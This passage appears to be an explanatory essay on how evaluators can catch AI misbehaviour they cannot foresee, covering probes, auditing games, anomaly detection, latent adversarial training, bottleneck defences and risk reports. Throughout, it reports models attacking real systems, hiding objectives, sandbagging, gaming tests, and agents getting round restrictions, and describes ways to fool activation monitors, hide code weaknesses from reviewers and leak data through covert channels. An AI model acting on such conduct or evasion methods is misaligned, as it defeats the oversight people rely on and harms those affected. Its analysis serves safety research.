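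Removing a sign of deception also won't necessarily stop the deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that the internal patterns useful for detecting deception can differ from those useful for controlling it.

### The search for a hidden objective

Auditors can also use a model's internals to look for a problem that nobody has described to them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which grade answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had read, for example, that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where chocolate didn't belong.

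The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many "features". Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from looking inside the model, because the winners could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the biases. AI agents later played the same game, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. Developers can search an ordinary model's training data too, but if the model picked up a bad tendency by trial and error, there may be no document that describes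 it.

A larger comparison gave mixed results. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in 56 models and gave an AI investigator five tools that use the models' internals. Some models had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On these, the investigator succeeded in 46.9% of runs with the tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confessing, it was slightly less successful with the tools than with chat alone.

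The tools helped a great deal in one case, where a model had a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator found the scepticism in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. However, two tools that only prompted the model in unusual ways found it in 15. In another case, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a strong clue that the model was writing code to match known test cases, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed it.

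*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team hid models' abilities and another tried to work out which models were affected. Probes and autoencoders showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after they knew the answers. They caution that these results are not strong evidence that the tools would have let the second team win.

### Tools that put activations into words

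A probe gives one score for a property that someone chose in advance. Other tools describe activations in words, so evaluators can read the descriptions without a particular question in mind. Anthropic used two such tools when it investigated its models' attacks on real systems.

One method, the template lens, averages the activations that come just before a given word in a large collection of text, then scores the word by how closely a new activation resembles that average. In the other, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model describes an activation in a paragraph and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the paragraph alone. This rewards informative descriptions, but some of their details may still be invented.

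The tools gave Anthropic some reason to doubt what Mythos 5 wrote while publishing its malicious package. The model called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions, but in 44 of these (19%) the NLA description indicated that the environment was real. At one point Mythos 5 wrote that it was on a simulated Stripe checkout page, while the NLA described a real one. The template lens showed words such as "perhaps" slightly elevated at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

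The investigators also interrupted the transcript at many points and asked the model about its situation. In 103 of 2,430 answers that denied any real harm, the NLA repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". The model may have been rationalising, but it was also writing an argument for carrying on, so the NLA may only have been describing the text.

Anthropic calls these results weakly suggestive and puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. That seems right, because the stronger evidence of biased reasoning came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, which needs no access to activations.

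Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve one of these tools, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model is using in its middle layers. The lens estimates how small changes in those layers affect later ones, averaged over many passages of text. The new version groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though the researchers present this as an early result.

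### Detecting unusual processing

Evaluators could also look for any unusual activity without defining deception. They would record activations from runs that people had checked carefully, then flag later runs whose activations differed too much from those.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, proposed a more ambitious version called mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a camera shows the diamond in its place. In the cases researchers trust, the picture looks right because the diamond is there, but if the AI has tampered with the camera, the picture looks the same for a different reason. A detector that could tell these reasons apart would raise an alarm even if nobody had thought of tampering. To build one, researchers would need an explanation of why the model produces its normal outputs, and they can't yet write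 one for a large language model.

David Johnston and colleagues tested simpler detectors in 2025 on "quirky" models, which answer differently when a particular name appears in the question. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can disguise a model's activations. Their attacks often reduced the share of harmful requests a monitor caught from 100% to zero, while the model still complied about 90% of the time. These attackers could calculate exactly how each change to the input would affect the activations, which a model normally can't do. But developers might accidentally teach a model to disguise its activations if they trained it until the monitor stopped flagging it.

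An anomaly detector also raises alarms about harmless novelties, such as the first request the assistant receives in Welsh. And if the assistant was already leaking salaries through the calendar in the trusted runs, and the people who checked those runs missed it, the detector would treat leaking as normal.

### Training without the dangerous input

In ordinary adversarial training, developers find an input that makes a model misbehave and train the model to handle it properly. They can't do this if they can't write the input, as with the RSA-2048 trigger. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger built on a suggestion by Christiano to propose a method in which the adversary only has to describe a kind of input, such as "a message that contains the factors". An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is and how likely the model would be to misbehave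 on it, and developers train the model with the aim of reducing the product of the two. The overseer would need to understand the model's internals well enough to make the second estimate, and nobody knows how to do that in general.

Latent adversarial training is a related but more practical method. The training program runs an example through the model's early layers, then searches for a small change to the activations that makes the final output as bad as possible. It adjusts the model's weights so that the output is good despite the change, and repeats this process many times.

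Suppose a model has one activation that is normally 0 and becomes 1 when the input contains the correct factors. Nobody can write such an input, but the program can set the activation to 1 directly, observe the bad behaviour and train it away.

Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the method in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). They planted hidden triggers in image classifiers, text classifiers and text generators, and held back some kinds of attack during training. The method usually made models more resistant to the unfamiliar attacks than adversarial training on inputs did, and usually left them better at their normal tasks. Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and others later used a version of it to remove backdoors from language models without knowing the triggers.

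The results depend on how large a change the program may make. If the limit is too low, the change may never reach the hidden rule. If it is too high, the program wastes effort on internal states that no real input could produce. The program also needs a way to score outputs as bad, so it can't train away a strategy whose harm nobody recognises. Developers may not learn whether the model ever had a dangerous rule, or whether the training removed all of it.

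### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

ARC has also studied how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in testing. Suppose a model misbehaves only when two internal signals are on together. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the first signal is on in 10 and the second in 20, but never both in the same run. By the 3/n rule, evaluators can conclude only that the model probably misbehaves in fewer than 300 runs per million.

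They can do better if the two signals are independent. They pair the first signal from each run with the second signal from every run, which gives 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, combinations. Both signals are on in 10 × 20, or 200, of these. That is 2 in a million, so a model with a million runs a day would misbehave about twice a day. But if the same unusual request tends to switch on both signals, they aren't independent, and the true rate could be many times higher.

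Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested a method of this kind in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small language models with one to four layers and tried to predict how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular, very unlikely token. They ran about four billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

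The methods that extrapolated from activations did better than simple counting, but importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling favors inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that bias. It has to find at least some inputs that come close to producing the output, which is hopeless for a trigger like the RSA-2048 factors. This is one reason ARC remains interested in methods that use a model's internals.

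Like sampling estimates, these estimates apply only to the kind of input they describe. An estimate that is correct for random text would not cover a stronger system that worked out the factors.

### The state of these tools in late 2026

The clearest practical success so far came from changing the model's activations during Anthropic's 2025 pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the model's rate of misalignment on existing tests had dropped to 0% because it recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate may be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's evaluation awareness. The method also revealed misbehaviour only in situations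 that evaluators had already written, so it didn't reduce the coverage gap.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* mentions a similar use of NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they revealed that the model suspected it was being tested even though it had not written that it did.

On 3 December, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. The team had aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, including finding the causes of bad behaviour and detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words.

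The second task is becoming more urgent. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of Anthropic's production monitors now rely on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

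Investigators don't always get to use such tools. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the 91-page report by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack and found no mention of "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't run the main model involved. Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody read its internals. That may be too hopeful, since Henry also quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long tasks by agents. Still, a probe for concealment would have had a target, because the agents in the attack were researching how to edit their own records.

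### Harm without deception

In Anthropic's own incidents, the models never tried to conceal evidence of what they had done. Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A perfect deception probe could have detected nothing. Even with Mythos 5, Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and a model that has convinced itself of something false may not intend to deceive. Evaluators could train other probes, for recklessness or for doubts that a model ignores, but they would have to think of each property to test for.

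Tools that put activations into words also have difficulty with ideas that people don't have. AlphaZero's chess concepts had no names before researchers extracted them. If the office assistant relied on an unknown weakness in an encryption method, an NLA might describe the assistant's activations with the nearest familiar idea, such as "encrypting a file before upload".

If the assistant knew that the encryption would fail and that its employer would object, a deception probe might flag the upload without identifying the weakness, even though no reviewer could find anything wrong. Probes could therefore give some warning of a strategy that people can't recognise. But the reviewers would have to take the alarm on trust, and if they had already dismissed thousands of false alarms that week, they would probably dismiss this one too.

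## Predicting kinds of strategy instead of particular plans

A bank can protect its gold without foreseeing every possible robbery. However they get in, robbers stealing a tonne of gold need a vehicle to take it away. Guards who search every vehicle leaving the building could stop a plan they would never have thought of.

Evaluators can try to reason about AI systems in the same way. Even if they can't predict how a stronger planner would reach a goal, they may be able to work out what it would need along the way.

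### Means that suit many goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things. A system whose only goal was to play good chess could play better with more computing power, and couldn't play at all if someone switched it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. His list of widely useful means includes resources, survival, better technology and keeping one's goals unchanged.

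Suppose a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If it ranks the ten outcomes in a random order, there is a 90% chance that its favourite requires staying on. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind about systems that plan perfectly in simplified worlds.

Trained models don't plan perfectly or have random preferences, and Turner has since warned against treating the theorems as evidence about such models. In 2024 the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that even random desires would favour only some of the means on Bostrom's list. They would give a system reason to keep its options open and its desires unchanged, but no general reason to gather resources. A model that only wants to finish its current task and then stop should have little use for extra resources.

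The summer incidents suggest that a modest goal offers little protection. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to complete their assigned tasks, yet they gathered help and got round restrictions. Nobody predicted their message board, but an evaluator who took Omohundro's argument seriously might have watched for this kind of behaviour and had a chance of noticing the board.

Some harm doesn't require any of these means. For example, a model doesn't need money, allies or extra computers to do safety research slightly worse than it could.

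### Steps that every plan must include

A bottleneck is a step that every plan for a particular harm has to include. To steal a large model, for example, a thief normally has to move its weights off the developer's computers. In May 2025 Anthropic described a defence that targets this step by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

If a model's weights take up a terabyte and data can leave the network at no more than one megabyte per second, stealing the weights over the network takes at least a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. This limit holds whether the thief is a spy, an employee or the model itself, and the company can rely on it without knowing how the thief got in. It doesn't apply to someone who carries the weights out on a disk or trains a copy on the model's answers.

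The models in the summer incidents also had to pass through a bottleneck, since they could reach their victims only through the internet. But the people running the tests had left the connection open or guarded it badly, so the bottleneck gave no protection.

### Attackers defined by their powers

Cryptographers specify what an attacker can see and do, but not what strategy the attacker will use. In one standard definition, the attacker picks two messages and receives an encrypted copy of one of them, chosen at random. The attacker can have any other messages encrypted for comparison, and must then say which of the two was chosen. A cipher is secure by this definition if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing.

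To prove that a cipher meets the definition, cryptographers usually show that any program that beats it could also be used to solve a mathematical problem that experts think is too hard to solve. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented, because it assumes only that they succeed. It stops being reassuring if the problem turns out to be easier than people thought, or if the attacker can do something extra, such as time the computer, as Paul Kocher did.

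In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that nobody can break a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. Soviet spies and diplomats used such pads, but in 1942 the people making them printed more than 35,000 pages twice. Shannon's proof no longer applied to messages whose keys were reused, and American codebreakers eventually read at least parts of about 3,000 messages.

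Engineers can take a similar approach to actions by listing the ones they permit and blocking everything else, a policy called default-deny. In 2005 Marcus Ranum, who designed some of the earliest commercial firewalls, included "enumerating badness", or trying to list every threat, among the six dumbest ideas in computer security. Antivirus companies were tracking tens of thousands of malicious programs, while Ranum used only about 30 programs. A computer that ran only those 30 would stop new viruses as well as known ones.

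AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a default-deny rule that anything not listed was out of scope, but the model sometimes didn't follow it. A firewall that drops any traffic not on its list doesn't depend on the model following a rule.

Default-deny fails when something on the permitted list can do harm. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had put a backdoor into an update from SolarWinds, a company that sells network software, and that up to 18,000 customers had installed the update. It carried the company's genuine signature, so a computer that ran only approved programs would have accepted it. AI agents make this problem worse because they need broad permissions to be useful, and an agent that can send email, for example, can ask other people to do almost anything.

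### A limit on every possible code

Suppose the office assistant tries to tell an outsider a colleague's salary, which could be any of 1,000 equally likely figures. The company's software lets it send the outsider only a single choice from ten meeting times. The assistant and the outsider may have agreed on any code in advance, including one that no person would understand.

Whatever the code, the outsider has to guess the salary from the meeting time. Ten possible times can lead to at most ten different guesses, so the outsider can be right for at most ten of the 1,000 possible salaries. The chance of a correct guess is at most 1%, compared with 0.1% without the message. Choosing a code at random doesn't help, because no code does better than 1%.

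This limit holds even if nobody inspects the code, so it covers strategies that evaluators could not recognise. But it assumes that the outsider sees one of only ten possible messages. If the outsider also sees when the invitation arrives, and the assistant can send it in any minute of an hour, there are 600 possible messages and the limit rises to 60%. If the assistant arranges three meetings, it has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, enough to reveal the salary exactly. The argument is still valid in these cases, but the company was wrong about what the outsider could see.

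The restriction also makes the assistant less useful. It can't add a friendly sentence to the invitation, because even a short one can be written in far more than 1,000 ways.

### The pathways in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic uses categories to assess the danger from its own models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* lists eight pathways to catastrophic sabotage from a later report, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August, uses much the same eight:

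- A model could hold back effort across safety research in general, or sabotage particular pieces of it.
- It could help future misaligned models by putting backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data.
- It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside Anthropic without permission.
- It could undermine research at other AI companies, or decisions in major governments.

These pathways specify where a model could do damage, but not how. The forty small changes that together opened up a payroll system would count as a backdoor in code, even though no reviewer could have predicted them.

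Anthropic divides the total expected harm from misalignment into three parts: harm from misalignment that arose by itself and acts through the eight pathways, harm through any other route, and harm from misalignment that someone planted deliberately. It argues separately that each is low. Its claim about other routes is headed "Threat modeling is sufficient", and is supported largely by the fact that Anthropic's staff thought hard about the question and found these pathways.

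That is weak support, because the same staff who wrote the list judge whether it is complete. People who saw Fischhoff's shortened diagram of car faults also greatly underestimated how much it left out. Still, eight broad categories are much less likely to miss a dangerous strategy than a list of several hundred scenarios.

Much of the report depends on its first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's checks on purpose. The fact that Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment is evidence that there isn't any, but it is much weaker evidence if this claim is false.

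Anthropic also argues that a model trying to do harm would probably need several attempts, that many of these would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that it catches at least one of ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But if the model needs only one attempt, the chance of catching it is 20%. If the model uses a method that the monitor can't recognise, it could make a thousand attempts without setting off an alarm.

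Anthropic acknowledges some of this, listing among the report's limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed with the rating in October, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

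METR's review was fairly light, because its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication. METR expects different terms in future, because it began this work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

METR thinks the risk is low mainly because current models aren't capable enough. If so, a missing pathway matters less for now, because a model too weak for any of the eight is probably too weak for a ninth, unless the ninth is much easier.

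### Google DeepMind's argument from missing abilities

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a more explicit argument of this kind in a safety case for running Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Theirs addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share.

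DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. One is stealth, the ability to get around human oversight as well as the most skilled people could. The other is situational awareness, a basic understanding of what it is and where it is running. Since every such scheme would need both, DeepMind only had to show that Gemini lacked one. It ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of such harm.

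*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning openly, but doubted that severe harm requires stealth at the level of the best humans.

DeepMind had argued that normal oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm. The reviewers replied by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a mistake in newly installed software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

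CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss fell short of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, not a scheme, but ordinary controls let through a very harmful change even though nobody was trying to hide it. A saboteur might have passed off the same change as a mistake.

The reviewers' stronger objection is that a model could use other abilities instead of stealth. An AI system that writes much of a company's code might get small weaknesses past the people checking the code, such as a change that makes a security scanner skip certain folders, because it produces more changes than they can read carefully. With superhuman speed and output, the model would need only moderate skill at hiding each change. DeepMind's tests of stealth did not measure speed or output.

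The model's surroundings can also make up for a missing ability. A model that knows little about its situation may learn a lot from its instructions, stored notes and tools. Barrett and colleagues diagrammed a deployed system with eleven components, including memory, access controls and human reviewers, but DeepMind's evaluations had tested only the language model at its centre.

They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. The conclusion will become harder to defend because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that stealth requires. Customers want an agent that understands its surroundings and can tell what other people know.

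The reviewers held the case to the standards they would expect for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. The case was useful as research because it named the abilities its argument depended on, so outsiders could look for strategies that don't require them.

### Hazards found from a diagram of control

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to find hazards by starting from who controls what. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Aerospace and car companies use STPA widely, and car companies use it partly to find the hazards that ISO 21448 covers.

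For the office assistant, an analyst would begin with the loss to prevent, such as outsiders learning staff salaries. The analyst would then draw a diagram of who controls what. In the diagram, the manager gives the assistant tasks, the assistant operates the email and file systems, and a security team receives logs and can cut off the assistant's access.

Next, the analyst takes each action in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Applied to the security team's power to cut off access, they might give these results:

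| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The team ignores an alert |
| Someone takes it when it causes harm | The cut-off interrupts a database move and leaves half the records on an open server |
| The timing or order is wrong | The team acts after the records have gone |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The team restores access before finding the cause |

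Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each of these and sets rules to prevent it. The second row leads to the database move, which the evaluators in the earlier example had never thought to stage. The analyst found it by asking a routine question about an action, without having to imagine a leak first.

In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for controlling an untrusted AI agent, and reported that the method could find causes of harm that less structured methods might miss. Barrett and colleagues' eleven-component diagram comes from the same tradition. Their whole review took about four person-months, which is a lot for a company that releases a new model every few months, but not for a decision about a dangerous model.

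The analyst asks the four questions about every action in the diagram, but not about actions missing from it. If the analyst doesn't draw a line from the assistant's calendar to the outsiders who can see it, the questions won't uncover the leak through meeting times.

### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose proving that an AI system is safe. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification. A valid proof covers every plan possible in the world model, including those nobody has thought of.

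Engineers have already done this for some software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. The proof assumes that the processor works as its designers describe, and it doesn't cover how long operations take, so it gave no protection against attacks like Spectre.

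AI systems can now write long proofs that computers check, so the labour of writing them is becoming less of an obstacle. The world model is a harder problem. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody can describe the physical world precisely enough for such proofs to mean much. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, someone would need an accurate mathematical model of the human body.

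Supporters reply that the world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for a range of possible events or combine several rival theories, and the proof can cover all of them. Engineers can also monitor whether events still fit the model and switch to a simple backup system if they don't.

This is a good answer for a machine with a limited job. A cautious model of a warehouse robot might allow for slippery floors and people moving in any direction at up to running speed, and engineers could still prove that the robot always stops in time. It works badly for an assistant that writes to people, because a cautious model would have to allow for almost any reaction to an email, and hardly any email would be provably safe. And if the model falsely assumed that a particular encryption method hides a message's contents, the proof would succeed even though the salaries would still leak.

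### The cost of broad categories

A broad category misses fewer strategies but also flags more ordinary work. Suppose a company's agents do 100,000 tasks a day, and reviewers look at every task in which an agent tries to get more computing power. Agents often rent servers for good reasons, so the reviewers might have 4,000 tasks to check each day. At five minutes each, that would take about 333 hours, enough work for more than 40 full-time reviewers.

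The company could flag only servers that someone outside the company pays for. That might leave ten tasks a day, which one person could check in a morning, but it would miss an agent that hid its own work on a server the company had paid for.

Automatic limits make broad categories more practical because nobody has to review each case. A £50 daily cap on an agent's spending restricts every plan that needs more of the company's money, but most ordinary tasks never reach it. The company's reviewers can then focus on requests to raise the cap.

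A category can also be wrong because the people who chose it don't know a relevant fact. In the eleventh century, clever people might have been certain that cooling a house required bringing in something colder than the room. A guard who turned away ice and river water would have stopped every plan they could imagine, but would have let in an air conditioner.

Evaluators therefore also need some testing that isn't tied to their categories. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers both kinds of testing. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four named risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to look for other serious risks, and to include open-ended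 testing for unexpected behaviour, the limits of a model's capabilities and emergent properties.

The clause on open-ended testing doesn't set a minimum amount, and the form of the testing also matters. Open-ended testing of one copy of a model by a few people could not have revealed what 1,200 of OpenAI's agents did together in a week.
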